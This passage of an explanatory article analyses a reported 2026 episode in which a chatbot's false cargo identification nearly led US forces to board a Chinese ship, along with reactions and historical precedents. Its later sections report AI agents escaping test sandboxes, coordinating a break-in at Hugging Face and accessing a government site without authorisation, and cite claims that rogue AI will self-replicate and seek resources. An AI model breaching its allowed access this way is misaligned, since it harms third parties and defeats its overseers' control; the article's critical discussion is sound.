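# Expert reactions to the 2026 AI intelligence error that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship

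## What CNN reported and who responded

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had written in an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned boarding and stopped the operation.

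The episode became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, by Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen. Lillis and Cohen relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, one of whom told them that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Almost everything others have since written about the case relies on this one article.

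The kind of chatbot at issue here is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that builds its answer piece by piece, with each piece a probable continuation of the text so far. Some chatbots first search documents or databases and add what they find to that text, which usually makes the answer better informed but does not guarantee that it is true. Specialists use the word hallucination for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations read as smoothly as correct answers, so users have to check the facts elsewhere. Newer models produce fewer hallucinations than older ones but still make errors, as the shipping trade magazine The Maritime Executive noted in its account of the case, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

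### The war with Iran

The US attack on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was under way by 3 March 2026, when fighter jets took off from the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln to support it. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer. One was an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iran attacked US forces in turn, and an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes this as the deadliest attack on US forces since the war began.

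The false intelligence report therefore reached commanders who were already fighting in the region and had aircraft, ships and boarding teams at hand. China was not at war with the United States, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Forcibly boarding a Chinese ship would have been serious even if the intelligence had been right.

### From the cargo list to the boarding teams

The events began with some intelligence the US military held about the Chinese ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. According to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed summary of the CNN article by the Israeli news site Ynet, this intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. Its parent organisation, Special Operations Command, oversees the American units that specialise in raids and similar missions. The ship was in the Middle East,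 where a different headquarters, US Central Command, is responsible for American forces.

An analyst at Special Operations Command entered the intelligence into a chatbot and asked about it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or had been built for the government. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a former senior US official familiar with defence and intelligence agencies' AI systems told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

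The chatbot combined open-source information, which anyone can obtain (such as news articles or commercial ship-tracking data), with signals intelligence from classified government databases. Agencies collect signals intelligence by intercepting communications or electronic emissions. From this material, the chatbot produced the answer that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

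Keating points out that CNN's article doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion about the cargo. The model may have invented the nuclear connection, or it may have misread real intelligence, such as an ambiguous description of industrial equipment. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination and writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion. CNN wrote more cautiously that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying".

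The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report in the standard military format, which added no information about the cargo. Ynet explains that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a summary for the maritime news site gCaptain, likewise suggests that the familiar layout made the flawed analysis resemble a conventional intelligence product. The report's claim had not been checked against independent sources.

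The report then circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm. Commanders treated it as accurate and began to plan an interdiction, which means stopping a ship at sea, usually to board and search it. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a post on a technology news site, reproduces several paragraphs of the CNN article. In those paragraphs, two of the four sources said that armed members of the military were preparing to board. One of those two, along with a third source, said that military planes were in the air.

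Officials examined the intelligence report more closely only just before the operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the interception. No American boarded the ship, which continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that the network did not specify where the ship was bound. No one has publicly explained what made the officials take a second look. If a routine check caught the error, the military's safeguards worked, although very late, but if somebody happened to ask the right question in time, the outcome depended on luck.

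CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. They said that organisations within the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing for faster adoption at the time, under a strategy he had released in January. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment after the article appeared, according to The Straits Times.

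### The reactions

The article came out in a month when the dangers of AI were already prominent in the news. The leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other organisations' networks during internal testing. On 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote publicly that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of this above 10 per cent. Most of that debate concerned rogue AI, meaning AI that acts against or beyond what its operators intended, whereas the chatbot in the CNN article had answered a question badly and people had believed the answer. Many of the reactions depend on this difference.

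Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, six days after publication. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reported that he and President Trump were expected to discuss AI.

The first responses were short posts on X, and Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026) collects several of them. Many came from journalists, including some at CNN. The CNN anchor Jim Sciutto called the story "truly alarming", and his colleague Aaron Blake, a reporter, paired it with a government post promising that the United States would remain "AI dominant". Trump had just announced that he would bar CNN's reporters from the White House, and another CNN anchor, Jake Tapper, shared that news alongside the article and wondered which story had upset the president. Two people outside CNN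 said more about the cause of the error. Patty Nieberg, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, blamed people who are "too lazy to check" what an AI system has made up. Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, accused the Pentagon of "pure incompetence". Neither offered evidence beyond the CNN article, and no other evidence was available on the day it was published.

News sites with different politics quickly picked up the story. On the conservative site Townhall, Bolt's (2026) *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* presented the episode as showing the limits of AI. On the left-wing site Truthout, Walker's (2026) *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* emphasized that both countries have nuclear weapons. The maritime press focused more on practice. Schuler paired the episode with a case from the week before in which AI had served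 an adversary. Anthropic said it had stopped a user linked to Iran from using its Claude models to gather information on US naval forces and build targeting material. To Schuler, the two cases suggested that maritime intelligence was already closely tied to AI.

Some later coverage changed details of CNN's report. The Jerusalem Post said a special operations analyst discovered the error, whereas CNN reported that the analyst wrote the faulty report and unnamed officials found the problem. The newspaper also implied that the incident occurred while Trump was waiting for Xi's visit, months after the actual date. A summary of Townhall's article refers to the limits of "autonomous systems", although humans questioned the chatbot and forwarded the result. These errors are small, but they make the AI's role look larger than it was, or the danger more recent.

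By 20 September, the coverage had begun to draw on expert opinion. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), a brief item for the news site Semafor, reported that analysts had warned of catastrophic miscalculations if militaries carelessly build AI into their defence systems. The warning was old, and CNN's article had already mentioned it. Ruberry also connected the incident to recent war games at Stanford University. War games are simulated conflicts in which people or AI models make the decisions, and researchers use them to study escalation, the steps by which a crisis becomes more violent or harder to stop.

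Longer arguments followed about a week later. Sam Biddle, a reporter at the investigative news site The Intercept, compared the attention given to rogue AI with that given to the ship. Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, a much stronger claim than anything CNN's sources are known to have said. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist who studies language models, took up a related theme in an opinion article for The Guardian. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarised their article on 2 October and noted that nobody had independently verified the incident, but its headline placed the near-miss in September instead of spring.

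Keating was one of the few to ask someone with experience of the job. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began her career as a US Air Force intelligence officer. She found the scenario entirely believable, because there were careless intelligence officers long before AI. Keating thought the case looked like a clear instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

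Schneider and Akers are the only people in the table below identified as former military intelligence officers. Most of the others are journalists, and Gebru and Bender research AI and language. Their views on how people use chatbots may well be sound, but they had no inside knowledge of how a command handles an intelligence report.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Field | Where | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
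| 18 September | Patty Nieberg | Military journalism | X, quoted by Raw Story | The danger comes from people who do not check what AI makes up. |
| 18 September | Travis Akers | Navy intelligence (retired) | X, quoted by Raw Story | The Pentagon is incompetent. |
| 18 September | Schuler | Maritime journalism | gCaptain | An AI error can move rapidly through an intelligence system and come out looking authoritative. |
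| 18 September | Bolt | Political journalism | Townhall | The episode exposed the limits of AI. |
| 20 September | Ruberry | News journalism | Semafor | Analysts have warned that careless use of AI in defence could cause catastrophic miscalculations. |
| 21 September | Walker | Political journalism | Truthout | A war between two nuclear powers could have been devastating worldwide. |
| 21 September | The Maritime Executive | Shipping trade press | Its own site | Companies that use AI hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. |
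| 28 September | Biddle | Investigative journalism | The Intercept | Imagined AI disasters distract the technology world from a real one. |
| By 2 October | Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender | Computer science; linguistics | The Guardian, summarised by Slashdot | Policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. |
| 2 October | Keating | Journalism | Transformer | Keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not remove the risk. |
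| 2 October | Jacquelyn Schneider | War-gaming research; former Air Force intelligence officer | Interview with Keating | AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. |

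## How well the account is supported, and whether a boarding could have led to war

A chatbot's mistake nearly caused a war only if US forces came close to boarding the ship and the boarding was likely to lead to fighting with China. CNN's sources give fairly good support for the planned boarding but very little for the claim that it would have led to war, although most of the headlines were about war.

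### What CNN's sources said

The four people who spoke to Lillis and Cohen did not all vouch for every detail, as the passages that Slashdot reproduced make clear.

| Part of the account | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The US military made plans to intercept the ship. | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board. | Two of the sources |
| Military planes were in the air. | One of those two, and one other source |
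| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". | One source |
| A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. | No number given |
| A US operation against a Chinese ship could have risked turning into an armed conflict. | CNN's own statement, with no source named |

Four sources is a respectable number for an article about a secret operation, but they may not have been independent witnesses. CNN describes them only as "familiar with the episode", which could fit an officer who helped to plan the boarding or an official who read about it weeks later. If all four had read the same internal account, their agreement would show only that CNN had described that account correctly. It is mildly reassuring that two of them knew about the boarding teams and a partly different pair knew about the planes, because that is less likely if everyone was repeating one document.

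The planes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the United States was at war with Iran and its aircraft would have been flying over the region anyway. CNN implied, but did not quite state, that these planes had taken off for the interception. Schuler made the connection explicit, writing that aircraft "had already been sent into the air". CNN also wrote that officials found the mistake "just before the planned operation", which could mean minutes or many hours.

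Someone in the right office could have observed whether teams were preparing to board, but the source's remark about war is a prediction about decisions that Beijing and Washington never had to make. The source may have been well placed to judge this, or may have been a specialist in something else who was alarmed by what had happened. In its own words, CNN is much more cautious, referring only to what an operation "could have risked".

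CNN could not identify the real cargo, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the chatbot's mistake was. A human analyst might also mistake industrial pumps for nuclear equipment, but mistaking grain for nuclear equipment would be much stranger. The public also doesn't know the ship's name, flag or owner, as Brittiney V (2026) points out in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, an article in a little-known personal newsletter.

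CNN also left open whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It might have been both, such as a company's model running on a government network. The chatbot's answer drew on classified signals intelligence, so either it had access to classified material or the analyst supplied some. Hegseth's January strategy was meant to give the military's three million personnel the leading American AI models "at all classification levels", according to a memo that The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN's article.

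### Whether anyone has confirmed the account

The US military neither confirmed nor denied the story when it came out. This is weak evidence, because militaries often refuse to discuss intelligence. It slightly supports CNN's account, because President Xi's visit was days away and the administration would have had good reason to deny a false story quickly.

China's government had also issued no statement by the afternoon of 18 September, according to Brittiney V. Two days later, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times covered the incident in an article by Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Feng interviewed two Chinese experts but quoted no Chinese official, and took the facts of the case from CNN. The ship's crew or owner could provide independent evidence, for example that US aircraft had followed the vessel, but Feng reported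 nothing from them.

AFP, Schuler, The Maritime Executive and Feng all attribute their accounts to CNN, and none adds a witness or a document. The number of articles about the incident can therefore give a false impression of how well journalists have confirmed it. Two weeks after publication, Slashdot still described the incident as unverified.

### How the retellings changed the story

Some writers who relied on CNN's article altered its claims, usually in a headline or a summary. One common change made a single person's opinion about war look like the shared view of several officials. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, an article for the American news site The Daily Beast, attributed the phrase "almost started a war" to "insiders", and Feng attributed it to "CNN's sources".

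Retellings also differ on who made the mistake. The summary accompanying the AFP story in The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while the story itself, like CNN's, attributes it to the chatbot. The Jerusalem Post wrongly credited the analyst with discovering the problem. It also attributed the boarding preparations to two sources and the planes to "the two other sources", which makes four sources instead of CNN's three.

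The retellings also made a less obvious change to what the analyst gave the chatbot. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Brittiney V likewise wrote that the analyst fed the manifest into the program. CNN reported only that the analyst used intelligence related to the manifest. An analyst with the actual manifest could have checked the chatbot's answer against the cargo list in a few minutes. That would not have been possible if the intelligence was, for example, a fragment of intercepted conversation about the manifest, so the retellings make the analyst look more careless than the evidence warrants.

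Some coverage also exaggerated the planned operation. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, an article for the technology site Engadget, summarised CNN's account as a claim that the United States had "nearly attacked" the ship. Brittiney V's full title refers to the United States almost striking it. A boarding party is armed and may end up fighting, but its purpose is to search or take control of a ship, whereas an attack is meant to damage or destroy. Raw Story wrote of a "shooting war", and Slashdot's misdated October headline described the cancelled boarding as a near "World War Three".

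Other writers filled gaps in the account with reasonable guesses. *USA o mało nie rozpętały wojny z Chinami* ("The USA nearly unleashed a war with China", 2026), from the Polish technology site WP Tech, says the parts were going to Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Iran is the obvious candidate, but CNN's opening lines mention only "a nuclear weapons program". Ornedo blames Hegseth's AI strategy in a headline. The strategy encouraged people in the military to use chatbots, but nobody has shown that this analyst used one because of it. Brittiney V writes that words such as "Iran", "China" and "nuclear" led the chatbot to produce the most dramatic story available. Language models can fail in this way, but nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the explanation remains a guess.

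Most of these changes make the incident sound more dramatic than CNN's evidence supports. The exceptions are mainly in the specialist press and the news agencies. The headlines on the AFP story and on the articles by Schuler and The Maritime Executive refer to a boarding or an interception and do not mention war.

### What would have had to happen after a boarding

If officials had not rechecked the intelligence, armed Americans would probably have boarded the ship. The crew would most likely have complied, as merchant crews usually do when they face armed sailors and aircraft. The Americans would have searched the cargo and found no nuclear parts. The United States would then have had to explain to China why it had stopped a ship because of a false report.

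A boarding could have become violent in several ways. Someone on board might have resisted, or a nervous member of the boarding party might have opened fire. A Chinese warship might also have been close enough to intervene, and a confrontation between the two navies would have been much more dangerous than a protest from a merchant captain. China has kept naval vessels in or near the Gulf of Aden since the end of 2008, originally to protect shipping from pirates, and in 2017 it opened a base in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa.

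Even a death on the ship would not have led automatically to war. China's leaders would have had to choose a military response over alternatives such as a formal protest, economic penalties or the seizure of an American vessel. The United States would then have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to fail to stop the exchange. Each step would have made the next more likely, but leaders could have halted the process at any of them.

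The ship's legal position would have affected how China reacted. In peacetime, a ship on the high seas is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, and other countries may board it without permission only in a few situations, such as suspected piracy. A country at war may also stop and search neutral merchant ships it reasonably suspects of carrying military goods to its enemy. The United States, which was fighting Iran, could have claimed this right, but the claim would have depended on the ship's destination, which is unknown. It is also unclear whether the ship flew a Chinese flag, and many Chinese-owned ships are registered in countries such as Panama or Liberia. Brittiney V argues that Beijing could treat the boarding of a Chinese-flagged or Chinese-owned ship as an attack on a sovereign asset. China might well have made that argument, but its legal case would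 have been weaker if the ship was registered elsewhere.

### Earlier incidents between the United States and China

The closest precedent is the Yinhe incident of 1993. In July that year, the United States relied on a false intelligence report to accuse the Yinhe, a container ship belonging to the Chinese state company COSCO, of carrying chemicals for making mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and US pressure kept it out of ports in the region, so it waited about three weeks in international waters. China eventually agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the ship with American experts present, and by 4 September they had established that the chemicals were not on board.

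China's Foreign Ministry demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources. The dispute caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. US intelligence officers made the mistake without a chatbot, so false reports about Chinese cargo are older than the technology. The case is less informative about a forced boarding, because the Americans never carried one out. Both governments had weeks to negotiate, and China consented to the search.

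A far more serious error occurred on 7 May 1999, when American B-2 bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding about 20 other people. In June, the US diplomat Thomas Pickering explained in Beijing that the CIA had intended to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. CIA officers had tried to locate the agency using an unsuitable method based on street addresses, and had picked the wrong building. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that one intelligence officer had doubted the target and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

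In Belgrade, as with the ship in 2026, commanders received a wrong identification that looked reliable, but in Belgrade nobody corrected it before the attack. American bombs destroyed a Chinese diplomatic building and killed Chinese citizens. Crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts and arms control talks. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton until a week after the bombing, and many Chinese people, including officials, never accepted that it was an accident. Even so, the two governments negotiated and did not go to war. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

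On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter jet and a US Navy surveillance plane collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. It released them after the United States sent a letter saying that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. China returned the plane in pieces in July. The incident shows that the two countries could resolve a crisis involving their armed forces and a death, but that they did so slowly, while China held the crew and the two governments argued over the wording of the letter.

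Brittiney V points to a more recent case, which looks more like the operation planned in 2026. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed US officials, reported that US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, seized cargo on its way from China to Iran, and let the ship continue. The officials said that the goods had both civilian and military uses and that they believed Iran wanted them for its missile programme.

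In this case, US forces carried out an armed boarding to stop Chinese goods from reaching Iran, and China is not known to have responded militarily. Brittiney V adds that the intelligence came from human sources rather than a chatbot, but gives no evidence for this. The comparison also has an important limit, because carrying cargo from China does not make a ship Chinese. Boarding a ship that was owned by a Chinese company or flew the Chinese flag would have challenged China more directly.

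### How much the earlier cases prove

None of the four incidents led to war, even though two of them involved Chinese deaths. This is good evidence against the idea that a boarding would probably have started one. If each incident had had an even chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war all four times would have been only about 6 per cent. If the chance of war had been one in ten each time, that figure would have been about 66 per cent. The calculation simplifies by treating the incidents as similar and unconnected, but it shows why a few crises that ended well cannot establish that the next one would be safe.

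Conditions in 2026 were also different, mostly for the worse. The planned boarding was a sudden armed operation that would have given diplomats much less time than they had during the Yinhe dispute. American forces were already fighting a war in the area and had lost soldiers to an Iranian attack, so they had reason to react quickly to any resistance. China was far more powerful than in 1993 or 2001. The Pentagon estimated in its 2024 report on the Chinese military that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, and China's navy had become the largest in the world by number of ships. This strength gives China more ways to retaliate and may make it feel less pressure to accept an insult. Both governments also know that a war would harm them more than it would have 25 years ago, which is a reason for restraint.

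Mistrust of Chinese shipping may have added to the danger. Brittiney V cites a September 2026 Reuters report in which two senior US officials accused COSCO, which had owned the Yinhe, of carrying hidden equipment for collecting signals intelligence. If such suspicions were already common in the spring, commanders may have found the claim about nuclear parts easier to believe. If the boarding had gone ahead and the search had been long, they might also have been slower to believe a Chinese denial.

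A major diplomatic crisis therefore seems the most likely result of a boarding, especially once the search had found nothing. Deaths on the ship were possible. War was unlikely but not out of the question, and the evidence is too thin for a useful estimate of its probability. "Almost started a war" fairly describes how close officials came to approving a dangerous act on false grounds, but CNN's sources are not known to have witnessed anything that shows the United States and China came that close to fighting.

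### Between a misuse of resources and extinction

Two of the later reactions were at opposite extremes. The Maritime Executive concluded that the incident was "merely a misuse of resources", because officials caught the error in time. Biddle wrote that it could have led to "the extinction of the species".

The Maritime Executive's phrase describes only the outcome, and the rest of its article treats the error more seriously. The Maritime Executive said a boarding would "almost certainly" have caused a significant diplomatic incident, and that a mistake of this kind could have started a broader conflict "in the wrong circumstances". Both judgements fit the earlier cases well, but the word "merely" does not, because it bases the seriousness of the error on its outcome. The false report passed every check until shortly before the operation, and the safeguards would have been just as weak if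 the last one had also failed. Airlines and regulators investigate near-collisions for this reason, even when the only consequence was some extra fuel use.

Biddle is right to consider what might have happened in a near-miss, but the outcome he considers is many steps away from a boarding. To cause human extinction, the boarding would have had to lead to a war between the United States and China, the war would have had to become nuclear, and the nuclear exchange would have had to kill everyone. The last step is doubtful even for a much larger war. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Even that war would leave survivors, and China has far fewer warheads than Russia.

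Biddle also complains that people who warn of rogue AI are vague about how a language model could end humanity. This is a reasonable complaint, but it also applies to his own claim. His claim has firmer support in that the early part of his chain of events, up to the preparations for a boarding, really happened. What would have followed a boarding is speculation, and each further step is less certain than the one before. The case for better checks on intelligence does not depend on the final steps being likely, because a war between two nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a one-in-a-hundred chance of it would be far too great a risk to take on an unchecked answer about a ship's cargo.

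## The argument that the danger was misplaced trust, not rogue AI

Several commentators on the planned boarding said that the chatbot pursued no aim of its own and did only what the analyst asked, and they concluded that the public was afraid of the wrong kind of AI disaster. Nothing in CNN's article contradicts their description of the chatbot. Their conclusion is harder to defend, because it depends on a comparison with other events in which AI systems did go beyond their instructions.

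### The September dispute over rogue AI

The best known of those events happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, so they can carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had intended them to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. It had also deliberately disabled software guardrails that would have prevented the break-in, according to *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), by the columnist Michael Hiltzik.

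Reports of similar incidents followed. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the AI industry, collected many of them in *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (2026). They included reports that Anthropic's Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and OpenAI's agents had taken control of a German wiki.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September turned the incidents into a public argument about human extinction. Coxon, who was 27 and had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said on the BBC's Newsnight that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable". The science writer Philip Ball found the alarm strange. In *We're all going to die, but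 not from AI*, an article for the British magazine Prospect, he pointed out that a junior researcher had set it off by repeating warnings others had made for years.

Politicians responded to the fear of rogue AI with proposals that included an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a halt to AI development. Other people were already complaining that such fears were a distraction. On 14 September, four days before the public learned of the ship, The Intercept published *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), which listed "AI war machines" among the things that talk of an apocalypse leads people to ignore. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published the same day in The Nation, another left-wing publication, took nearly the opposite position, advising readers to be afraid and calling for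 aggressive regulation. CNN's article gave one side of this existing argument a new example.

### Kelly Hayes's sentence

Kelly Hayes, an American writer and activist, made the argument most clearly. In *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, published in her newsletter on 21 September, Hayes (2026) wrote that a war almost began because "a machine was wrong, and human beings believed it". She added that the machine had not wanted anything and had not gone rogue.

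Hayes's claim that a war almost began is weakly supported, since it was the opinion of one unnamed source. Her claim that misplaced trust caused the incident is much better supported, although the analyst trusted the chatbot, while the commanders trusted what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. A warning to distrust chatbots might have helped the analyst, but it could not have helped the commanders unless somebody had told them how the report was made.

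There is little sign that Hayes's wording spread, but other people made the same point. On the day CNN published, Patty Nieberg had already blamed people who do not check AI's inventions. The political commentator Caitlin Johnstone made a variant of the argument on 22 September in *The Real Danger Of AI Is That It Is Run By Evil Warmongers* (2026), blaming the people who run the military more than those who trusted the machine. The version closest to Hayes's came a month later from Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University. Thorne (2026) wrote in *The Real Skynet Trap* that machines don't need superintelligence to cause a catastrophe and "just have to be wrong – and trusted by the humans in charge". The Welsh news site Nation.Cymru republished the article on 20 November as *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*.

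Thorne may have read Hayes or reached the same conclusion from the same facts. The only large audience figure is for the news itself, as Katie Bo Lillis's X post announcing CNN's article had 1.05 million views when Johnstone reproduced it. That figure indicates how many people may have seen the story, but doesn't measure how many accepted Hayes's interpretation.

### The robot vacuum cleaner

Hayes wanted to show that the ship deserved more attention than the escaped agents. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

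1. A wrong answer and human trust brought the United States close to war, without any machine pursuing a goal.
2. The so-called rogue agents had received a task from people, and carried on past the intended limits because people had built those limits badly.
3. Companies can avoid this without much difficulty, for example with an air gap, which means that the test computers have no route to the public internet.
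4. The ship is therefore a far more relevant illustration of the dangers of AI.

She compares the agents to her robot vacuum cleaner, which might clean the hallway when she meant it to clean only the living room, because nothing stopped it from leaving.

Good evidence supports the second step. Hayes reports that the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests run by one young company, Irregular, whose sandboxes had live internet connections. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute quoted by Hiltzik, also blames the people who failed to make the tests safe. She warns that words such as "escape" and "scheme" make the software seem more human than it is.

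However, the vacuum cleaner comparison leaves out what the agents did after the limits failed. Torres calls the agents at Hugging Face a "swarm", and METR, which audited the break-in, described coordination among them.

The vacuum cleaner in Hayes's comparison only has to roll through an open door to reach the hallway, whereas the agents in the OpenAI incident worked together to find and exploit weaknesses in another company's defences. Hayes acknowledges that this incident was "somewhat more elaborate" than the others, but she does not mention the coordination, which is the hardest part to fit into her comparison.

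In *The Other AIs* (2026), Meghan Houser, a writer for the newsletter The Contrarian, gives two reasons to be careful with METR's findings. She argues that the agents' messages resembled the chatter of rogue hackers because companies designed the programs to imitate that kind of language. She also considers METR biased, because one of its leading staff members expects AI to transform the world within about a decade. Both points cast doubt on any conclusion about the agents' motives, which investigators have to infer partly from the agents' wording. They matter less for the break-in itself, which happened regardless of how the agents wrote. Houser still calls the attack a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology.

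Hayes's third step is also too optimistic. An air gap can contain a test, but customers use agents to search websites, send messages and run programs on connected computers. Torres cites a report that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics site during a research task. Torres also quotes the news site Axios, which reported on 26 September that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some had occurred in the real world rather than in internal tests. "Problematic" is broad and probably covers many trivial cases, but badly built sandboxes cannot explain the incidents that happened outside one.

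Evidence that the agents at Hugging Face were only doing their job does not count against the fear that an AI could cause harm by pursuing an assigned task too far. Hayes herself mentions an example of this fear, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys humanity in the process. She calls it "goofy", and it is certainly far-fetched, but Bostrom's machine also acts without malice. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans the wrong room has also gone beyond what its owner intended, and the result is harmless mainly because the robot can do so little.

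### Biddle on real and imagined disasters

Sam Biddle made a better comparison, likening the tests to a disastrous demonstration of a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. This keeps the responsibility with the people who ran the tests without making the technology sound harmless. The comparison is still incomplete because a missile that veers off course has malfunctioned, while the agents broke in to do the task engineers had set them.

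Biddle's main complaint was that technology companies, politicians and journalists were worrying about loosely imagined scenarios, such as a new biological weapon or thousands of agents hacking all vital infrastructure at once. Meanwhile, few people seemed interested that a language model under direct human supervision had come close to provoking a conflict between two nuclear powers. He concluded that people should be asking the US Department of Defense the questions they were asking about rogue AI.

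He is right that the proposals in Congress did not fit the case. An emergency switch for AI systems would not have helped the officials who cancelled the boarding, because no AI system was out of control. They needed to know where a claim about the cargo had come from.

Biddle's title exaggerates in adding that "no one seems to care". News organisations in several countries covered the ship incident within days. Lillis's post also drew about as many views as a prominent post about rogue AI by Joshua Achiam, whom Torres describes as a former OpenAI employee. Achiam wrote on X on 1 September that rogue AI systems would exist, copy themselves and try to acquire resources, and his post had 1.19 million views when Torres reproduced it. However, two posts are a tiny sample, and the figures come from different dates. Biddle could fairly reply that he was writing about what politicians and technology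 companies do, and that the ship incident led to far fewer proposals than the break-ins did.

It is also unclear whether fear of extinction distracts from other dangers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The first group became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments could not show how editors or members of Congress divide their time, which is where Biddle sees the problem. Even so, Houser, who shares his irritation, concedes that the alarm led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation.

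### Gebru and Bender on unreliable systems

Five years before the incident, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that developers were building ever larger language models without enough thought about the risks. One of their concerns was that the models produce fluent text without any connection to meaning, while readers naturally assume that somebody meant it. The analyst may have made the same assumption.

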